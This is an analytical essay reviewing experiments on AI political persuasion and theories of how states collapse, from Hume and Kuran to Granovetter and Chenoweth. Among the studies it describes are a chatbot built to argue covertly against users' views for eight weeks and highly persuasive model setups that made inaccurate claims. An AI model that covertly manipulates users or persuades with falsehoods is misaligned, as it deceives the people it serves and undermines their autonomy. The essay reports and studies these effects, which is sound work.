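In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with some of the best human persuaders they could hire. British adults rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation of about 14 minutes. They didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

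| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 12.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap but did not close it.

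The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two studies, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness.

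AI also persuaded people to donate money. On average, canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for Save the Children persuaded people to give the charity an extra 6.6 pence out of a £1 bonus, while the AI persuaded people to give an extra 21.3 pence.

Changing opinions and prompting action may need different methods. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The approaches that changed the most opinions did not win the most signatures.

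### Many facts, some of them false

An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), compared ways of making a chatbot persuasive, using 76,977 responses covering 707 political issues. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

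Training for persuasion had a larger effect, at least on weaker models. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. Dissident groups and provincial propaganda offices could therefore both have a persuasive chatbot.

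About 30 percent of the claims made by the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. Listeners are bad at noticing false claims. In the 2026 study with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt the persuader had lied to them.

But telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. An honest AI might therefore lose little persuasiveness on a subject with plenty of true facts to cite. The case for living without a state isn't such a subject, because although an AI could truthfully cite many crimes of governments, it couldn't point to a large modern society that had done well without one.

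It may be easier for AI to make people doubt their government than to make them believe in an alternative. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* offers some support for this. Chatbots that argued against people's views on issues such as housing and immigration made them less confident in those views for up to 21 days, while chatbots that argued for their views didn't make them more confident.

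### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Most of these experiments paid people to sit through a political argument. In everyday use, a chatbot has to wait for the subject to come up or risk annoying its user by raising it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much this matters, using a chatbot service built for the study. The 3,160 participants first used the service for four weeks to get comfortable with it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever a conversation gave it an opening. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

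Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. A single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a fuller set of three questions, the covert effect was detectable but only about a tenth as large as the effect of the open conversation.

In the covert group, the chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of people never came across the argument, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about the economy. Lack of exposure doesn't explain everything, though, because people whose habits gave the chatbot the most chances to bring it up heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, and changed their minds no more. Users also rated the covert version as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

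Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to be restrained and didn't train it to persuade. A determined company could make its chatbot push harder, but users would then be more likely to notice and leave. Cost is less of an obstacle. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) cites a study that estimated chatbots cost $48 to $75 for each voter they persuade, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Traditional methods, however, currently reach large numbers of people more easily.

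### What is left after ten months

The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to one model remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the debaters study 5 to 10 months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. It is impressive that a 15-minute conversation still had any effect after so long, but an effect that small wouldn't bring down a government.

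Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. With durability added, a rough formula is

$$\text{lasting shift} = \text{share reached} \times \text{immediate shift} \times \text{share that lasts}$$

Suppose 70 percent of a country thinks its government has a right to rule. An AI reaches 60 percent of the population, moves opinion among them by 21 points, and 14 percent of that effect lasts. The lasting shift is

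$$0.6 \times 21 \times 0.14 \approx 1.8$$

so about 68 percent still accept the government. These figures come from different studies of much less important questions, and only show how quickly a large effect in an experiment can shrink.

### From a policy to a state

Few people have firm opinions about basic income, and AI has moved firmer opinions less. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments in which chatbots argued for presidential candidates or party leaders. In Canada and Poland, they moved opposing voters by about 10 points. In the United States, two months before the 2024 election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. The effects may have been smaller there because Americans had been arguing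 about Trump for nine years and most had already made up their minds.

Lisa Argyle, who studies AI persuasion, told Science News that a chatbot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate but not their view of their own (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). If loyalty to a ruler works the same way, people might come to think better of dissidents without thinking any worse of the ruler.

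AI can change some deeply held beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, a larger effect than that of the open conversation in their own study. Although a conspiracy theory can be close to a world view, it usually rests on factual claims that a chatbot can rebut one at a time, whereas loyalty to a country often doesn't.

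The closest test in a coercive state didn't use AI. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) recruited 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave some of them free tools to bypass internet censorship for 18 months. Nearly half of the students given the tools never used them. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that without further encouragement fewer than 5 percent used them to read foreign news. With a reach of 5 percent, the lasting shift in the formula falls to about 0.15 points.

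For four months, other students also received newsletters about foreign sites and could win small prizes in quizzes. They kept reading foreign news after the prizes stopped. Their trust in China's government was 21.3 percent lower than that of students without access, and they were more willing to act to bring about change. On a combined measure of knowledge, beliefs and behaviour, access and encouragement moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

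Yang told the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look." A chatbot could do that for everyone at almost no cost, which is the best support here for the hopeful view. In Chen and Yang's simulation, giving all students the same encouragement would lead enough of them to seek out censored news to inform the whole student population.

Even so, the students had turned against a particular government. Many of them planned to do postgraduate study abroad, where other governments would tax and police them. The argument that AI will dissolve states depends on people rejecting rule by force itself, and no experiment described here measured whether they do.

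A society based on agreement would also need people to tolerate those they disagree with. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), chatbots reduced polarisation over the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted a month. But Argyle and colleagues found that making people's opinions more moderate had weaker and inconsistent effects on how far they would respect their opponents' democratic rights.

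### When the ruler has a chatbot too

Each listener in the debaters study heard only one side. A ruler would respond with his own AI, and if two equally good persuaders reached the same people, much of their effect might cancel out.

Competition could also favour whoever is right. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two AI models argued for different answers to questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges picked the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. That is encouraging for an honest critic of a dishonest government. But the debaters could quote the story to support the correct answer, and no quotation can settle whether people would be safe without a state. The judges also heard both sides in full, which a dictator would want to prevent.

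A ruler can make his opponents' AI less persuasive without blocking it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that people were less persuaded by a chatbot after being warned about its political bias. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a short general warning also reduced persuasion. A state broadcaster could give such a warning every evening. Dissidents could warn people about the government's chatbots, but they would reach far fewer people.

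Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides depend on the same few models, whoever decides what those models will argue for has the advantage. In a dictatorship, that is likely to be the government. A ruler also has the easier task if AI is better at spreading doubt than belief, because he doesn't need people to admire him as long as they suspect that anyone else would be worse.

### A persuader people talk to every day

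All this evidence comes from existing models, and mostly from short conversations with an unfamiliar AI. A future AI might have taught someone to read, helped her through a divorce and talked with her for thirty years. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective when the reader already knows the sender.

Using more computing power to train a model seems to make it only a little more persuasive. The trend in the 2025 study implies that a hundred times as much would add about 3.2 points. But two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently. The trend is also weak evidence about a superintelligence, since it was fitted to early chatbots.

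Repetition could matter more. If each conversation moves someone by $a$ points, and a share $r$ of the accumulated effect remains when the next one takes place, the total rises towards

$$\frac{a}{1-r}$$

If each conversation shifts a person's view by $a = 12.9$ points, and a fraction $r = 0.4$ of that shift remains when the next conversation comes a month later, the total shift approaches 21.5 points. With daily conversations and $r = 0.95$, it would approach 258, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so at some point each new conversation must shift views less than the one before. Nobody knows where that point is. Velez and colleagues saw no clear sign of the effect building up over eight weeks, but they tested passing remarks. Researchers are only starting to collect data on repeated arguments. *Talk2AI* (2026), for example, follows 770 Italians through four rounds of conversation.

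Suppose a far more persuasive AI reached everyone and turned opinion against the government by 60 points, and half of that shift lasted. Acceptance of the government would fall from 70 percent to 40. Present results don't rule this out. But the AI would need daily access to the whole population for years, and a ruler who could grant or refuse that access would want the AI to support him. Stronger persuasion therefore makes control of the AI more important, and gives little reason to expect that the AI will favour freedom.

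### Would it count as consent?

If an AI persuaded a whole country to give up its state, people might doubt that the choice was voluntary, even though nobody had used force.

One common view is that persuasion becomes manipulation when it is hidden. By that standard, the covert chatbot was manipulative and the open one was not, although the open one changed far more minds. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and it still shifted their views. The philosopher Robert Noggle argues that manipulators try to give people beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulators themselves consider faulty. On his account, an AI that sincerely offered what it took to be good reasons wouldn't be manipulating anyone, even if its arguments were irresistible.

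Someone can be unable to resist an argument and still be free. A student who follows a proof can't help accepting the theorem, and nobody thinks her teacher has coerced her. But a proof works only if the theorem is true, whereas the election chatbots moved people towards whichever candidate the researchers had assigned. If a machine could have convinced someone of the opposite just as easily, his agreement reflects which side the machine argued for and is very little evidence that the side was right.

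*DeliberationBench* (2026) suggests a way to check whether an AI has helped people think about a political issue. It compares how people's opinions change after talking to an AI with how opinions changed in past deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens studied and discussed an issue before giving their views. If the changes match, the AI has probably helped people think. This is a sensible test for a tax or a housing policy, but it would be much harder to apply to abolishing the state, because somebody would first have to hold a fair deliberation on that question.

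A defender of AI persuasion could reply that people in a dictatorship never freely chose their beliefs, since they got them from state schools and television. That is a good reason to let them hear the AI's case, but it doesn't show that they would be any freer if an AI they couldn't resist replaced state teaching they couldn't resist either.

People could protect themselves by hearing an equally able opponent and waiting before they decided. Most of the AI's effect in the debaters study had faded within ten months, so a vote held the day after people heard the AI might go differently from one held a year later. They would also need to be able to reverse their decision, which would be difficult once they had disbanded the army and somebody else had raised one.

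## Would a state fall if its people stopped believing in it?

Even if an AI turned most of a country against its government and the effect lasted, people would still have to act on their new beliefs. Each person would have to decide whether to act without knowing how many others would.

In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), David Hume asked why the many let the few govern them so easily. He reasoned that the many are always stronger, so rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion". He thought this was true even of despots. A Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, but he needed guards to do it, and he had to lead the guards "like men, by their opinion". In another essay, Hume observed that a sultan could take any subject's life but couldn't impose a new tax.

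One of the opinions he had in mind was that the existing government is as good as any other that people could easily set up. People who hate their rulers may therefore keep supporting them if they can't see what would come next.

Hume treated fear as secondary. One man can't hurt many people by himself, so a tyrant is frightening only because people expect others to carry out his orders. His power rests partly on "the presumed opinion of others". A whole country could despise its ruler and still obey him if everyone thought that everyone else was loyal. La Boétie's tyrant falls when his subjects stop supporting him, but they have to stop at about the same time. If the police can arrest 500 people in a night, someone in a crowd of 1,000 has a one in two chance of arrest, compared with one in 200 in a crowd of 100,000.

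Hume's argument assumes that the guards are human, as do most theories of revolution, so obedient machines would undo it.

### Discontent that nobody can see

The Czech dissident Václav Havel described a greengrocer who puts a sign saying "Workers of the world, unite!" in his window. The greengrocer doesn't care about the slogan and only wants the authorities to leave him alone. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means publicly professing support one doesn't feel, usually from fear. Each sign also makes the next shopkeeper think the party is secure.

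In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argued that people hide their dislike of a government as long as the opposition looks weak. A trivial event that makes the opposition look slightly bigger can bring down a government that seemed unshakeable. Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that people don't enjoy pretending, so each has a point at which the discomfort outweighs the danger.

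Communist governments across Eastern Europe collapsed later that year, and Kuran explained their fall in the same way. In Leipzig, about 70,000 people marched on 9 October and the security forces let them pass. A week later about 120,000 marched, and within a month the Berlin Wall was open. In a poll a few months afterwards, 76 percent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

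The theory explains the surprise well, but it is hard to test because it depends on opinions that people were hiding. A simpler explanation for the timing, which doesn't depend on private opinions, is that protest had become safer. Soviet tanks had crushed uprisings in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but by 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev had made it fairly clear that he wouldn't send them again.

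### A hundred people in a square

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) showed how much can depend on one person. A person's threshold is the number of others who have to join a riot before he will. Imagine 100 people in a square with thresholds from 0 to 99, one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins him, then the person with threshold 2 joins them, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

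If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the riot ends with one rioter. The first person still breaks the window, but everybody else is waiting for at least two rioters. The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as a "demented troublemaker" among "solid citizens".

In general, let $r_t$ be the share of people who have joined by step $t$, and let $F(x)$ be the share whose threshold is at or below $x$. Then

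$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t)$$

and the crowd stops growing when $F(r) = r$. Applying this to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve gives the following results.

| Average threshold | Standard deviation | People who join |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | about 1 |
| 29 | 12 | about 1 |
| 25 | 12 | about 4 |
| 24 | 12 | all 100 |
| 25 | 13 | all 100 |

Lowering the average threshold by one point makes almost no difference in the first pair and a huge difference in the second. The small lasting effects found in research on AI persuasion could therefore be harmless to most governments but bring down a few, though a one-point change in opinion isn't the same as a one-point change in threshold. People in the last row are no more willing to riot on average than those in the third, but they differ more from one another, so an AI that divided people could be as dangerous to a ruler as one that persuaded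 them.

Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each person a probability of joining,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{m(T-L)}}$$

where $T$ is the person's threshold, $L$ is the percentage of the crowd already taking part, and a smaller $m$ means more random behaviour. With $m = 0.2$, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter joins 45 percent of the time. A gap of one person is then much less likely to stop the crowd. Macy and Evtushenko also found that such randomness can start a riot where nobody was willing to go first, and that its effects grow with the size of the group. In a country of millions, the police can't rely on catching the one person who would start things. They have to keep everyone else's threshold high.

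### How AI could change the thresholds

Software could let people commit to a strike without going first. An app might collect signed promises and reveal them only after 100,000 people had joined. But the police could add 99,000 fake citizens to trigger the release and read the real names, so the app would need to check that people were real without learning who they were.

AI can also show people what others know or want. *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Erica Chenoweth, 2025) reports on a Harvard workshop of activists and researchers. One participant said that Russian activists ran an algorithm on polling-station video in 2018 to find likely ballot stuffing by comparing how many people voted with how many came in. The government then stopped releasing such footage. Other participants suggested using AI to follow police movements or spot infiltrators, and running small language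 models that work offline.

At a second workshop, reported in *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026), organisers described using chatbots to check that supporters carry out their plans. Many supporters responded warmly even when they knew they were talking to a machine. But participants agreed that governments had adopted AI first. Most of these uses are still proposals, and the organisers planned to test the most promising tools rigorously in late 2026.

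A ruler can raise thresholds by arresting people early. In Granovetter's first crowd, arresting the person with threshold 0 prevents the riot, and arresting the person with threshold 10 stops the riot at ten people. The ruler can also create fake supporters, so that someone who hates the government reads a thousand cheerful comments and concludes that no one else does.

Movements could fake supporters too, but once people know how easy it is to invent a crowd, they will trust online numbers less. That loss of trust hurts a movement more than a ruler, who does well enough if people are unsure and stay at home. Chenoweth and colleagues warn that activists who use fabricated media may make the public distrust them.

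### What Chinese censors removed

If rulers fear coordination more than disapproval, their censors should focus on posts that could lead people to act together. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) tested this in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*. They downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in early 2011 before censors could reach them, then checked which ones had disappeared. They drew about 127,000 posts at random for closer analysis from more than 3.6 million on 85 topics.

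Chinese censors removed posts in large numbers during events that might bring people onto the streets, including posts that supported the government. Harsh criticism of the government didn't make a post more likely to be removed. King and colleagues later submitted their own posts to Chinese sites and found the same pattern.

Later work qualifies this. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, pointed out that many of the sampled posts concerned policies on which the government had asked for comments, so censors had an obvious reason to leave them alone. *Dilemma of Criticism* discusses a rival view, that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The evidence that censors target collective action has held up better than the claim that they ignore criticism. But that evidence dates from when people did most of the censoring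 by hand, and software that can read everything makes it less necessary for censors to choose what to target.

### Why unarmed campaigns win less often

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2008) compares major violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and argues that nonviolent ones succeed more often because they attract wider support and give soldiers and officials more reason to change sides. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extends the count to 628 campaigns that tried to overthrow a government or win territorial independence. Among the 565 that had ended by 2019, 51 percent of the nonviolent campaigns and 26 percent of the violent ones succeeded.

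People may choose peaceful methods where they expect them to work, which would exaggerate the difference in success rates between peaceful and violent campaigns. Chenoweth reports that the difference remains after accounting for regime type, military strength and repression, but organisers probably know things that no dataset records. "Success" also means only that a campaign achieved its aim within a year of its peak, so a campaign to remove a dictator counts even if another dictator replaces him.

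In the 1990s, as many as 65 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, although the average campaign involved only 2.7 percent of the population at its peak. A government can therefore fall even when nearly everyone stays out of the campaign, so an AI might not have to persuade a whole country. Which people it persuaded, and whether they included soldiers, would matter more than how many.

Since 2010, 8 percent of violent campaigns and fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent ones have succeeded. Movements demanding democracy have failed about 90 percent of the time over the same period, according to Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab.

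In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed changes in the movements. The average campaign had shrunk to 1.3 percent of the population, and more than half had a violent fringe, up from about a third. People could fill a square overnight through social media, but they had no organisation that could plan or negotiate, and the police could watch them more easily. By 2025 Chenoweth also blamed technology that autocrats had kept working in their favour. The two explanations are hard to separate, since better surveillance could be why fewer people turn up.

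Movements also rely too much on demonstrations. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) summarises research by Chenoweth and others showing that strikes and boycotts often weaken a regime more than huge marches do. People would lose the ability to strike if machines did their work.

### Protests in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms. Young people were already angry about corruption, and on 8 September they marched in Kathmandu, where police shot and killed 19 people. The prime minister resigned the next day. Thousands of protesters then used Discord, a chat service, to debate what to do next, and a poll there favoured Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. She became interim prime minister on 12 September, after talks involving the president and the army. Digital tools helped protesters assemble and agree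 on a candidate, though nobody could check who had voted.

In Madagascar, protests over water and power cuts began the same month, with much of the organising online. They succeeded after an elite army unit joined them in October. The president fled, and the unit's colonel took power himself.

Elsewhere, governments have shut down the internet. Tanzania did so on election day in October 2025 as protests spread, and its president claimed victory with almost 98 percent of the vote. Iran did the same in January 2026, while its security forces killed thousands of protesters. An organising tool that needs a connection stops working in a shutdown, when protesters need it most, so activists want models that can run offline on a phone.

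Chenoweth and colleagues give two examples of protest that used AI more directly. In Belarus, activists put forward a chatbot as a fake candidate to protest against limits on the opposition. In Venezuela, AI newscasters reported on Nicolás Maduro's 2024 crackdown, when showing a journalist's face could have been dangerous. Both got around censorship without bringing down a ruler. Maduro stayed in power until American forces seized him in January 2026, and his vice-president then took over the government.

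In each of these countries, armed people decided the outcome. Where a leader did fall, somebody else was running the same state within days.

### Living without a state

For a state to dissolve, people would have to choose not to replace its ruler. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013) that they could safely do so. He imagines a villager who locks vandals in his basement, then demands that his neighbours pay him for the service or be locked up too. Nobody would think he had the right to do this. Huemer asks why a government has the right to do much the same thing, and he finds the usual answers, including consent and democratic voting, unconvincing.

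People who accepted this wouldn't have to start robbing each other, because robbery would still be wrong. Huemer would replace the police and courts with competing security firms and arbitrators, much as Schumacher would, and he would do it gradually. This is a better case for dissolving the state than one that requires people to become morally perfect. But a sudden revolution would give the firms and arbitrators no time to develop.

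The classic reply comes from Thomas Hobbes, who lived through the English Civil War. Suppose two families want only to farm in peace, with no authority over them. Neither can be sure of the other's intentions, so each buys weapons. Each then sees the other arming and has a reason to strike first, so they could end up fighting out of fear alone.

Huemer answers that people of roughly equal strength have too much to lose from fighting, so sensible ones will avoid it. He adds that a state still leaves people with a dangerous neighbour, the state itself, which nobody can resist. His first point is weaker when strength is unequal or changes quickly. A family whose neighbour is about to receive a hundred armed robots has a much stronger reason to attack now, before they arrive.

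Somalia offers evidence for both views. Its dictator, Siad Barre, fled in January 1991, and for years no central government replaced him. War and famine killed hundreds of thousands of people in the early 1990s, as Hobbes might have expected. But when the economist Peter Leeson compared the last years of Barre's rule with 2000–05, he found that 14 of 18 measures of welfare had improved. Clan elders settled disputes under customary law, and private firms provided cheap telephone calls.

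The comparison makes statelessness look better than it is, because Barre's government was brutal and already at war with parts of its own population. Foreign aid and better medicine would also have contributed to the improvement. Leeson shows that having no state can be better than having a very bad one, which should matter to people who live under such a state, but his evidence is much less useful for judging what people in a country like Norway would lose without theirs.

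Armed groups also took the state's place. An alliance of Islamic courts took over most of southern Somalia in 2006, and the militant group al-Shabaab still taxes people in the areas it controls. In the north, clan leaders in Somaliland negotiated a peace without a central authority to impose it, then used that agreement to build a new government, which has since held several competitive elections. Somaliland has been much more peaceful than the south.

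### How fast can people build something else?

The historian Timothy Garton Ash joked in 1989 that revolution had taken ten years in Poland, ten months in Hungary, ten weeks in East Germany and ten days in Czechoslovakia. Belief in a government can collapse quickly, but the new leaders in these countries took over working ministries, police forces and courts, which took years to reform.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think advanced AI will be transformative, but argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than AI's abilities, and that this will set the pace of its effects on society. A drug discovered faster with AI, for example, must still go through years of clinical trials before it can cure anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which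 treats AI as comparable to electricity or the internet.

Their argument is about society in general, but it fits the building of a stateless order fairly well. An AI could write rules for a network of private courts in a minute. But people would learn whether to trust those courts only by bringing real disputes to them, watching powerful people lose, and seeing whether they paid. AI could therefore speed up the fall of a government much more than its replacement, and anyone with an army could exploit the gap between the two.

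Kapoor and colleagues consider existing institutions an important source of stability, but think they need serious reform and that people should study how to remove the obstacles to it. A court system that used AI to settle small claims in a day might gain support gradually, which would be closer to Huemer's plan than to Kuran's revolution.

Others expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles. It might run the courts itself from the first day without taking bribes, but if it had to impose its rulings by force, it would be a state.

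Slow institutions also constrain rulers. Until a dictator has finished replacing his army, he still depends on his soldiers, who may have realised that he plans to replace them.
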